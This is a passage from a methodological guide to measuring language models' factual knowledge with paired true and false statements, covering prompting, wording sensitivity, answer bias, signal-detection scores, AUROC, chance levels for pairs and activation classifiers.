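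| Check a random sample of negatives by hand | No errors in 299, for a limit of 1% | Find which relations or tails cause the errors, and correct the rule that produced them |
| Count each tail in true and in false statements | Equal counts within each relation | Shuffle the tails again |
| Train a classifier on word counts, with relations held out | No better than with swapped labels | Find the words with the largest weights and make the wording uniform |
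| Train a classifier on single statements, across relations and within each one | No better than with swapped labels | Remove pairs with similar spellings, or drop the relation |

When a negative turns out to be true, replacing its tail or dropping the whole pair keeps the numbers of true and false statements equal. Changing its label to "true" would leave the pair with two true statements and no false one, and a model that always answers "true" would gain a point.

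One error usually means there are others like it. If a checker finds that Honolulu, used as a false answer, is actually correct, the builder should suspect every negative about flight connections. After correcting the cause, the builder needs to draw a fresh random sample, because the old one no longer represents the set. The builder also needs to repeat the other checks, since dropping pairs can upset the balance of tails.

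Wording is much easier to repair in statements made from templates, where changing one line corrects every statement that uses it. Repair was harder in Wu and Wei's pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which Claude wrote. Wu and Wei tracked one-sided words during the writing, but among roughly 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Another round of edits reduced the difference to 7,377.

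If the builder can't remove all the bad labels, anyone who uses the set needs to know the estimated error rate. They can then correct the measured false-alarm rate with

F = (F′ − mH) / (1 − m).

With F′ = 0.18, H = 0.90 and m = 0.10, this gives back the real rate of 0.10. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of m. If a hand check shows only that m is between 0 and 14%, the real false-alarm rate in this example could be between about 6% and 18%.

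## Asking the question and scoring the answers

Once the statements have passed these checks, the tester has to get a clear true-or-false answer from the model on each one and combine thousands of answers into a score. A careless choice at either step can produce a score that understates the model's factual knowledge or counts guesses as knowledge.

### Getting a verdict

Bai and colleagues put each statement inside a plain question that ends "True or False?" They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This is a sensible default because random picks can reduce accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small open models on trivia questions at seven temperatures. The base version of Llama-3-8B answered 59.2% correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

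Some of the models Bai and colleagues tested could not answer from the instruction alone, so each prompt included one solved example to show the format. A model that has learned a fact can still score badly if it doesn't answer in the expected format. When Luo and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B true-or-false questions about people's lives, it got 1.2% right, while random guessing would get 50%. Alpaca, the same model after further training to follow instructions, got 65.1%. That training added few facts, if any, so most of the gap comes from learning how to answer.

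A solved example can also bias the model's answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured whichever label was most common or most recent among the examples. It is safer to show one true and one false statement, neither from the test, and to swap their order in half the prompts.

The tester can read the verdict from the text of the reply, which is easy with most models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 152,788 replies to yes-or-no questions, and all but 369 began with "yes" or "no". A few models answer much less clearly. Hasan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear yes or no to 61.5% of the questions. They counted those replies as wrong, so its accuracy was 20.2%. Testers should therefore report the share of unusable replies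 separately.

The other way is to read the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word. This takes less computation and gives a graded score, but the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. The more probable word can also differ from the answer the model goes on to write, which Liu and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on the probabilities.

Web search, documents and other tools have to stay off, or the test measures how well the model looks things up. Each statement also needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has just accepted Hawaii as Obama's birthplace can reject Chicago by elimination. Reasoning before answering can be on or off; either setting is defensible if every model gets the same one and it is reported with the results. Reasoning adds no outside information, but a model may use it to work out a fact from other facts.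 Hasan and colleagues turned it off wherever they could.

### How much the wording matters

Bai and colleagues asked five OpenAI models 100 questions in five wordings, such as "Can you confirm if this statement is true or false?" They measured the agreement between wordings with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement, or how often two wordings get the same answer. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the same mix of answers were assigned to the questions at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Of the five models tested, which are now of historical interest only, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.645 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.285. The three smaller models had negative values, so their answers matched less often than expected by chance.

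A newer figure looks much better, but it comes from changing the answer labels, which is a milder test than rewording the question. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tried ten versions of the labels, such as "accurate" or "correct" in place of "true", on 500 fact-checking items. It reports a kappa of 0.886 for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The agreement expected by chance was also very high, at 0.85. With two possible answers, that means the model gave one of them about 92% of the time, so much of its consistency came from giving the same answer to most items.

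Stronger models can still be sensitive to wording. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented citations, compares four prompts on 150 citations. Switching from the standard prompt to the other three changed 17.4% of the verdicts overall and 25.8% for GPT-5.1. A single change of wording could move the false-alarm rate (the share of real citations that a model called fake) by 10 to 37 percentage points.

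These tasks differ from judging a short statement about a birthplace, which may be less sensitive. The safest course is to ask every statement in several wordings, using the same wordings for both statements in a pair, and to report the range as well as the average. Using the test itself to choose the best wording for each model would inflate the scores.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Many models favour one word when they are unsure but still have to answer. Braun tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models judged legal texts, first by choosing between two labels ("valid" or "void") and then by answering a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, all five answered "no" more often than they had chosen the corresponding label, such as "void". GPT-4o answered "no" to 2,145 of 3,394 questions, but had chosen the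 corresponding label for only 1,265.

The models preferred the word "no" itself, rather than disagreement. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" meant that the clause was valid, yet four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had picked the second label. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found something similar when models played survey respondents and judged the mood of news headlines. The models rated 23.2% of headlines positive when asked whether each one was positive. When asked instead whether each was negative, they said "no" so often that the positive share rose to 59.3%.

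Neither study used facts from a knowledge graph. Models also differ in which way they lean, so a tester can't assume a lean towards "no". Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short logic questions, such as whether something probable is also possible. They measured lean as accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. It ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Larger models also leaned both ways, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model leans when it lacks a fact.

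A model's lean toward one answer also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made them more inclined to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. A tester who tells one model that half the statements are false should tell every model, since that sentence can change the lean without adding facts about any particular statement.

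### One example, scored several ways

Suppose a model judges 1,000 true statements and their 1,000 false partners. It accepts 900 of the true ones and 400 of the false ones, so its hit rate H is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate F is 0.40. The table compares it with a model that always answers "true" and one that tosses a coin.

| Score | Example | Always "true" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1/2 + (H − F)/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
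| Difference, H − F | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower of the two class accuracies | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off, c | −0.51 | About −3.3 | 0 |

Accuracy and the difference H − F carry the same information, and neither shows that the example model gets 90% of the true statements right but only 60% of the false ones. The lower of these two class accuracies, which Hasan and colleagues call the floor, does show the weakness on false statements. In their study, it revealed that several models did poorly on one class. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing, but a floor of 0.095. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The floor depends on both what a model knows and its lean toward one answer, so a low floor doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the facts.

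The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Imagine that every statement gives the model some amount of evidence for "true". The amounts for true statements form one bell curve, and those for false statements form another of the same width, further down the scale. The model answers "true" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves is

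d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between them, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25. The example model has d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −0.51. A negative c means the model leans towards answering "true". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm.

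If a model accepts every true statement, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy adds half an answer to the count and one to the total, which turns 1,000 out of 1,000 into 1,000.5 out of 1,001. This makes d′ and c finite, but not always useful. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell word pairs they had produced themselves from pairs they had received. Nearly all recognized their own pairs every time, so d′ and c both depended only on the false-alarm rate and couldn't separate sensitivity from lean. The same will happen when a strong model accepts every true statement in an easy factual probe. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are then more informative than d′ and c.

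The assumption that the curves have equal widths is also doubtful. Cacioli compared models' confidence in their right and wrong trivia answers and found that confidence varied more for the right ones in every condition. An adjusted measure, dₐ, allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s·z(H) − z(F)),

where s is the width of the lower curve divided by the width of the upper one. If s is 0.6, the example model's 1.53 becomes 1.24. But s can't be worked out from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and the adjusted measure can be fragile. At one temperature it put Mistral ahead of Llama-3 by 1.97 to 1.39, while AUROC put Llama-3 ahead by 0.773 to 0.713. Cacioli warns that Mistral's dₐ depended on how the analysis grouped the confidence scores.

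### From accuracy to the share of facts known

An accuracy of 75% doesn't mean that a model has learned 75% of the facts, because guessing alone earns 50%. A simple know-or-guess model can separate the two. Assume that the language model knows a share k of the facts and judges both statements about each of them correctly. For every other fact it guesses, answering "true" with the same probability g for either statement. Then

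H = k + (1 − k)g,

F = (1 − k)g.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves H − F = k. With equal numbers of true and false statements, this is the same as

k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The example model therefore knows 50% of the facts. Its guessing rate g, the share of its guesses that are "true", is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. If its guesses on the two statements in a pair are also independent, the 1,000 pairs divide as follows.

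| Verdicts on the pair | Known | Guessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the true one, rejects the false one | 50% | 8% | 58% |
| Accepts both | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Rejects both | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Rejects the true one, accepts the false one | 0% | 8% | 8% |

So 58% of pairs are fully right, although the model knows only 50% of the facts. Lucky pairs and reversed pairs are equally common, because each takes one guess of "true" and one of "false". The share of reversed pairs is therefore an estimate of the share that the model got fully right by luck.

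The accuracy of the estimate of k depends on its assumptions, which partial knowledge violates most easily. Suppose a model has learned nobody's birthplace but can rule out five in nine of the false tails as implausible, for example because they pair a Japanese name with a village in Peru. If it accepts 90% of everything it can't rule out, its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 4/9 × 0.90 = 0.40. The formula then gives k = 0.50, even though the model has learned none of the facts. Using false tails that are harder to rule out reduces this error.

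False beliefs, by contrast, lower the estimate. A model that has learned that Obama was born in Chicago gets both statements in that pair wrong every time, rather than guessing, and each such pair cancels one that the model knows. If the model believes he was born in a third city, it rejects both statements, and the fact counts as unknown.

The guessing rate may also differ between true and false statements, for example when the true tails are more common places. This changes k directly, and balancing the tails is the best protection. If g varies only from head to head, k is still correct, but the model gets fewer pairs fully right. Suppose the model accepts every statement about the more famous half of the heads it doesn't know, and 60% of the statements about the other half. Its average g is still 80%, but lucky pairs fall from 8% to 6%.

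Signal detection theory predicts a different result when the lean changes. Suppose a more lenient instruction raises the example model's hit rate to 99%. If the model knows half the facts and guesses "true" more often on the rest, its false-alarm rate rises to 49% and its accuracy stays at 75%. If it instead moves a cut-off along two bell curves with d′ = 1.53, its false-alarm rate rises to 79% and its accuracy falls to 60%. The tester can run the probe with a strict and a lenient instruction and see whether H − F or d′ changes less. If H − F changes a lot, twice the accuracy minus one is not a reliable count of known facts.

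### Pairs have a chance level too

Some researchers give credit only when a model judges both the true and the false statement in a pair correctly. A model that always answers "true" then scores zero, but a model that guesses can still pass some pairs. If it answers "true" with probability g regardless of the statement, it passes a pair with probability g(1 − g), which is 16% when g is 0.8 and at most 25%, when g is 0.5.

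The 25% limit assumes independent guesses. A model can exceed it by guessing when a relation has only two possible tails. If half the people in a test are men, a model that accepts every statement ending in "male" and rejects every one ending in "female" passes half the pairs.

Wu and Wei used this rule to select facts that a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, already knew, and they expected larger models to know them too. The facts were for a dataset in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim, and they were selected this way so that agreeing with a false claim would be flattery rather than ignorance.

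The filter kept 71,708 pairs. If the small model judged all 575,922 pairs in Truth, that is 12.5%, half the share that would pass if its answers were coin tosses. A model that knew nothing and answered "yes" at random to either 85% or 15% of statements would also pass about 12.5%. The pass rate is therefore no evidence that the small model knew any of these facts, though it may have known many. The number of reversed pairs would help show whether it did. If there were also about 70,000 reversed pairs, nearly all the passes could be luck, but if there were only a few thousand, most passes probably came from knowledge.

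Pairs that pass through lucky guesses matter more here because Wu and Wei turned every kept pair into ten kinds of conversation, for 1,434,160 examples in all. A stricter filter could pair each true statement with three false ones and require the model to judge all four correctly. A model that guessed independently on each statement would then pass at most about 10.5% of facts. Repeating the same question helps less, because a model at temperature zero tends to repeat its guess.

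### Ranking statements by P(True)

A verdict hides how close the decision was. P(True), the probability that the model gives to the answer "True", keeps that information, and AUROC measures how well it ranks true statements above false ones. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Statement | Label | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Hawaii | True | 0.9 |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | False | 0.7 |
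| Natalie Portman was born in Jerusalem | True | 0.6 |
| Natalie Portman was born in Ulm | False | 0.2 |

Of the four ways to match a true statement with a false one, the true statement scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the fourth, the true statement about Portman and Jerusalem scores lower than the false one about Obama and Chicago, perhaps because the model is more likely to answer "true" about Obama. In both pairs, the true statement scores higher than its false partner. Comparing statements only within pairs removes the effect of a familiar head entity, and some researchers define knowledge by this kind of ranking. Guessing scores 50% on either measure.

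AUROC doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies, so a model that leans strongly towards "true" can still score well. As Cacioli points out, this also means that AUROC can't show the lean, so the tester needs to report the hit and false-alarm rates beside it. AUROC figures computed from verdicts aren't comparable with those computed from probabilities. For example, the verdicts of the model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.40 give an AUROC of 0.75, but its graded scores would give 0.86 if its evidence followed two bell curves of equal width.

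How the tester calculates P(True) greatly affects how well it separates true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. In English, the plain probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.618. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.744.

The probability of "True" alone probably does worse because a model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "Yes" or "The". Suppose one statement gets 0.30 for "True" and 0.05 for "False", and another gets 0.40 and 0.50. The probability of "True" alone ranks the second statement higher, although "False" is more probable for it. Dividing the probability of "True" by the sum of the two gives scores of 0.86 and 0.44, which ranks the first statement higher.

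Srey and colleagues got a slightly better result in English, 0.778, without asking the model for a verdict. They compared the probability the model assigned to a statement's wording after a phrase describing true statements with the probability it assigned after a phrase describing false ones. Averaged over all eight languages, this method and the divided P(True) were about equal.

A model can rank statements well and still give inaccurate probabilities. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a P(True) of 0.8 are true. Srey and colleagues measured the average gap between the probabilities and the share of statements that were true, where 0 is best. The gap was 0.34 for the plain probability and 0.21 for the divided one. A cut-off of 0.5 may therefore be a poor choice. The tester can use separate pairs to choose a better one, which often removes much of a model's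 bias toward one answer.

### Letting the model say "I don't know"

Some tests let a model decline to answer, and how often it does so depends partly on whether it is encouraged to. In *HALLMARK*, one Claude Sonnet model answered "uncertain" for 8.7% of citations when encouraged to use that answer, up from 2.0%.

Luo and colleagues score such answers with three numbers:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect),

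recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + declined),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and recall more often describe a single class. Precision is then the share of "true" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true statements that the model judges true. Under that definition, a model that always answers "true" gets an F1 of 67% on a balanced test, and one that always answers "false" gets 0. Readers need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its scores.

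Luo and colleagues chose F1 so that a model couldn't get a high score by answering only when its confidence was high. But guessing also raises F1. Suppose a model correctly judges half the statements and declines to answer the rest. Its precision is 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%. If it guesses on the rest instead, all three are 75%. A model that guesses on every statement still gets 50%.

Liu and colleagues' method, GraphEval, has three scores of its own. For each true triple τ and the set N of false triples made from it,

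score(τ) = max(0, A(τ) − average of B(τ′) over all τ′ in N).

A is the credit for the true statement, and B is the penalty for each false one. Both are either 0 or 1.

| GraphEval score | A is 1 if the verdict on the true statement is | B is 1 if the verdict on a false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "True" | "True" or "I don't know" |
| Truthfulness | "True" or "I don't know" | "True" |
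| Informativeness | "True" or "False" | "I don't know" |

If each fact has one false partner and the model answers every question, correctness is the share of pairs in which the model judges both statements correctly, so it has the same chance level of up to 25%. Liu and colleagues also write that a model scores 0 on all three measures if it calls a true triple false, but their formula for informativeness doesn't give that score.

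The next table applies the formulas to a model that has learned half the facts and either guesses or declines to answer on the rest, and to one that always declines.

| Score | Guesses when unsure | Declines when unsure | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' F1 | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| GraphEval correctness | 58% | 50% | 0% |
| GraphEval truthfulness | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| GraphEval informativeness | 100% | 50% | 0% |
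| Right minus wrong, as a share of all statements | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The first two models know the same facts, but their scores match only in the last row. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, guessing on a balanced test gains nothing on average. This is a simple way to compare models that decline at different rates, though it has the same weaknesses as the know-or-guess model.

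A model that always declines to answer gets a perfect truthfulness score. This explains why LLaMA-2-70B had the highest truthfulness of the five models in GraphEval, 0.993, but scored only 0.006 for correctness. In the sample that Liu and colleagues questioned directly, it answered "I don't know" 3,536 times out of 4,000. The smaller LLaMA-2-13B declined 104 times and scored 0.959 for correctness.

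Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognizing which facts they haven't learned. That is possible, but it is hard to check with a model that declines almost every question. The 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned almost none of the facts that the smaller model could judge. More likely, the two models differed in how they interpreted the instruction to answer only "if you know". Rerunning the test without the option to decline would show which explanation is better.

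These scores are also estimates, because a classifier predicted most of the answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 true triples from DBpedia and made 2,000 false ones. They asked the models about each triple three times and took the majority answer. They trained the classifier on 70% of the results and tested it on the other 30%, where its F1 against the real answers was between 0.85 and 0.93 for the three LLaMA models. On one type of hardware, the classifier handled 118 triples a second, while LLaMA-2-70B took about 11 seconds to write answers for one.

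The sample's label counts are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues define the labels in two ways. In one place, "True" and "False" are the model's own answers, and in another they mark whether the model answered correctly. LLaMA-2-13B has 2,100 "True" labels and 1,796 "False" ones. If the labels are the model's answers, these counts fit a model that is nearly always right about an even mix of true and false statements. If they mark correctness, the model was right only 54% of the time when it didn't decline to answer, which hardly fits a correctness of 0.959.

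Gemma-2B has similar counts, 1,760 and 1,786, but a correctness of 0.024. Those figures make more sense as counts of right and wrong answers from a model that gives nearly every statement the same verdict. Neither definition fits both models well, so the counts are unsuitable for calculating hit rates. The Gemma prompts, unlike the LLaMA prompts, also began the reply with "The answer is", which may explain some of the difference between the two families.

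### How precise the score is

Two verdicts about the same fact aren't independent, so a confidence interval should treat the pair as one observation. Give each pair 1 if both verdicts are right, ½ if one is and 0 if neither is. In the know-or-guess example, 58% of pairs score 1, 34% score ½ and 8% score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.32. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval is

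0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.32 / √1,000,

or 75% plus or minus 2.0 percentage points. The interval for k is twice as wide, so the share of known facts is 50% plus or minus 4 points.

Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of 1.9 points, so pairing barely matters here. It would matter more if the model always gave the same answer to both statements about a fact it didn't know, because the margin would then shrink to about 1.5 points. Counting reworded questions as new evidence is a more serious mistake. Five wordings of each statement produce 10,000 verdicts, and treating them as independent gives a margin of 0.8 points, but the real margin is still close to 2 if the wordings mostly get the same answers.

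For AUROC, d′ and the floor, a confidence interval is easier to get by bootstrap than from a formula. A program draws 1,000 pairs at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Each draw must keep all the wordings of a pair together. If the tester wants to generalize to relations outside the test, the program should draw whole relations instead. The interval will then usually be much wider, because there are only 37 relations.

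Comparing two models on the same statements also requires a paired test. Suppose model A alone is right about 120 of 2,000 statements, model B alone is right about 80, and both are right or both wrong about the other 1,800, so model A leads by 2 points. If the models had taken separate tests with accuracies near 75%, the margin of error on that lead would be about 2.7 points, and the lead could easily be noise. McNemar's test, which Braun used to compare question wordings, uses only the 200 statements on which the models differ. A split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the test treats the two statements in a pair as independent, so for a factual probe it is better to bootstrap the difference between the models by resampling whole pairs.

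## What a score shows about what the model knows

A tester can measure a model's accuracy precisely without knowing what produced it. Suppose a model accepts "Arthur Rimbaud was born in Charleville" and rejects "Arthur Rimbaud was born in Osaka". It may have learned where Rimbaud was born, or only that he was a French poet, which is enough to make Osaka unlikely.

### Four ways to reach a correct verdict

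| What the verdict rests on | Example | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model has learned that Rimbaud was born in Charleville | Ask where he was born, without offering an answer |
| Partial knowledge | It has learned only that he was French, and rejects Osaka | Replace Osaka with another town in northern France, such as Reims |
| Inference | It has learned that Malia Obama's parents lived in Chicago, and concludes that she was born there | Compare people born in their parents' home town with people born elsewhere |
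| Luck | It has no information about the person and guesses correctly | Ask about several false tails for each head |

Partial knowledge can account for most of a high score. Suppose a test has one true and one false statement about the birthplace of each of 100 French poets. A model knows the birthplaces of 30 and only the nationality of the other 70, so it accepts any French town for those 70. If all the false tails are foreign cities, it judges every statement correctly. If they are all French towns, it judges both statements correctly for 30 poets but accepts both for the other 70, so its accuracy is 65%. Correcting for guessing gives estimates of 100% and 30% of the birthplaces known, and only the second is right. A tester can see how much of the score comes from partial knowledge by using both kinds of false tail with the same heads.

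Inference is harder to detect because an inferred answer looks the same as a recalled one. The most informative head entities are those whose circumstances suggest the wrong answer. If a model does well on people born where their parents lived and badly on everyone else, it is probably inferring the birthplaces rather than recalling them.

Extra false tails reduce the effect of luck. If each true tail comes with five false ones, a model that guesses each verdict independently gets all six right at most 6.7% of the time.

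Another useful control is a set of facts too recent for the model to have learned, such as the record labels of albums released after its training data ended. If the statements have passed the checks on tails and wording, accuracy clearly above 50% must come from partial knowledge or inference, and these probably contribute similarly to accuracy on the main test.

### Recognizing an answer and producing one

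A true-or-false question supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognize it. In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the same facts in several formats. The facts came from Google-RE, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia that covers birth dates, birthplaces and places of death.

| Format | Correct, as a share of answers given | Expected from guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
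| True or false | 77.4% | 50% | 55% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 50.6% | 25% | 34% |
| Short answer | 19.6% | About 0% | 20% |

The last column is (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. For true-or-false questions, this equals twice the accuracy minus one. ChatGPT therefore seems to know 55% or 20% of the facts, depending on how the question is asked.

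These figures exclude the many questions that ChatGPT declined to answer, so the three percentages may describe different subsets of the facts. Luo and colleagues also chose the wrong answers at random, which let the model rule out many of them from partial knowledge. Ruling out answers helps on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, but it helps little when the model has to name a town or a date itself.

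Wording also explains part of the gap. When the multiple-choice questions were sentences with a blank to fill, ChatGPT got 61% to 64% right, or 48% to 52% after correction, which is close to the true-or-false result. The difference between true-or-false and multiple choice may therefore be mostly due to wording. Short answers to the same kind of sentence were right only 2% to 5% of the time, partly because models often declined or returned the blank marker unchanged. Under every wording tried, ChatGPT did much worse at producing an answer than at choosing one.

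The 20% figure may understate what the model knows, and the rest may not all be guesswork, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models about facts in both directions. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Wikipedia mentions the band first, so asking for the club is the direct question and asking for the band is the reverse one. GPT-5 answered the direct question for 82.9% of the facts it could reproduce when given the original passage, and the reverse question for 74%.

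With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one. However, the two directions need different answer options, and the wrong options for the reverse questions may have been easier to rule out. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a failed short answer as proof that the model never learned the fact.

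### Knowledge as a ranking of possible answers

Both formats give a verdict on a single answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by comparing many. For a question q, they collect correct answers (including different ways of writing the same one) and plausible wrong answers, and use the model to give each a score. The degree of knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

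K(q) = pairs ranked correctly / all correct–incorrect pairs.

In the full definition, K is the average over all wordings of the question, and a model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1. The score can come from the model's outputs or its activations, so the definition covers both what a model expresses and what a classifier can extract.

The study tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples. The questions covered the relations spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The study excluded relations such as occupation, where a common answer is often right, and place of birth, where a town and a country can both be correct. It also excluded "child", partly because answering it often draws on knowledge of the person's spouse.

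For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used another language model to mark them. They added the listed correct answer when it was missing from the sample, which happened for 64% of questions. Because the model produced the wrong answers itself, they are much harder for it to reject than random names.

They then scored every answer in four ways. Two scores used the probability that the model would write the answer, one of them adjusted for length. The third was P(True), and the fourth came from an activation classifier trained on other questions about the same relations.

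P(True) ranked the answers better than either version of the writing probability in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The activation classifier did better than all of these in every combination, with an average relative improvement of 40% over the best of the other scores (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The improvement was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

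One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
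| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above three. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie gets no credit. The classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

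Suppose a factual probe included this triple and counted a P(True) above 0.5 as "true". Gemma would classify "Volvo Buses" as true. If the false tail were Stellantis, a car maker, Gemma would classify it as false and get both statements right. If the false tail were BMW Group, Gemma would classify both statements as true. The choice of false tail alone would therefore determine whether Gemma appears to know who makes the bus.

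The classifier ranks the answers perfectly, but all six of its scores are below 0.5, so it would reject every answer at that cut-off. Its ranking may be partly due to the name, because "Volvo" appears in the question and in both correct answers.

Some facts that these models almost never state can still be detected inside them. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%.

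Gekhman and colleagues warn that a model can recognize an answer as wrong without knowing the right one. Half of a factual probe consists of false statements, and correctly rejecting Osaka as an answer shows only that the model has some reason to doubt it. They therefore rank the correct answer against many plausible wrong ones for the same question, instead of classifying unrelated statements one at a time. However, their method takes a lot of computation, and they used only one wording per question and no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

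### How truth classifiers improve with model size

Wu and Wei tested activation classifiers on much larger models, with single statements instead of ranked answers. With a million labelled statements, the classifiers' error on the seven Qwen2.5 models, measured as 1 − AUROC, followed the curve

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86, so halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

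Other families improve at different rates. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Gemma-4, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.93 for Ministral-3. Halving the error takes a model six times as large at the Qwen3.5 rate and hundreds of times as large at the Ministral-3 rate. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will do on a model from an unfamiliar family.

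Classifiers for larger models also needed fewer labelled statements. The one for the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the one for the largest needed about 240.

This trend may occur because larger models have stored more of the facts, or because they represent truth in a form that a classifier can read more easily. Partial knowledge can also contribute, since larger models have probably learned more about each person's country and period, which helps them rule out implausible tails. A test that ranked several close alternatives for each head, as in *Inside-Out*, would help distinguish these explanations.

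### A theorem about judging and generating

If a model often misjudges whether statements are valid, does it also write false ones? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a connection for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. In its simplest form, their result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

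- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
- **err_iiv** is the error rate on a task they call Is-It-Valid. Half the examples are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones.
- **δ** measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements the model classifies as valid.

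In the Is-It-Valid task, the classifier calls a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|. The model isn't asked a question, so the task is closer to the writing probabilities in the Volvo example than to P(True).

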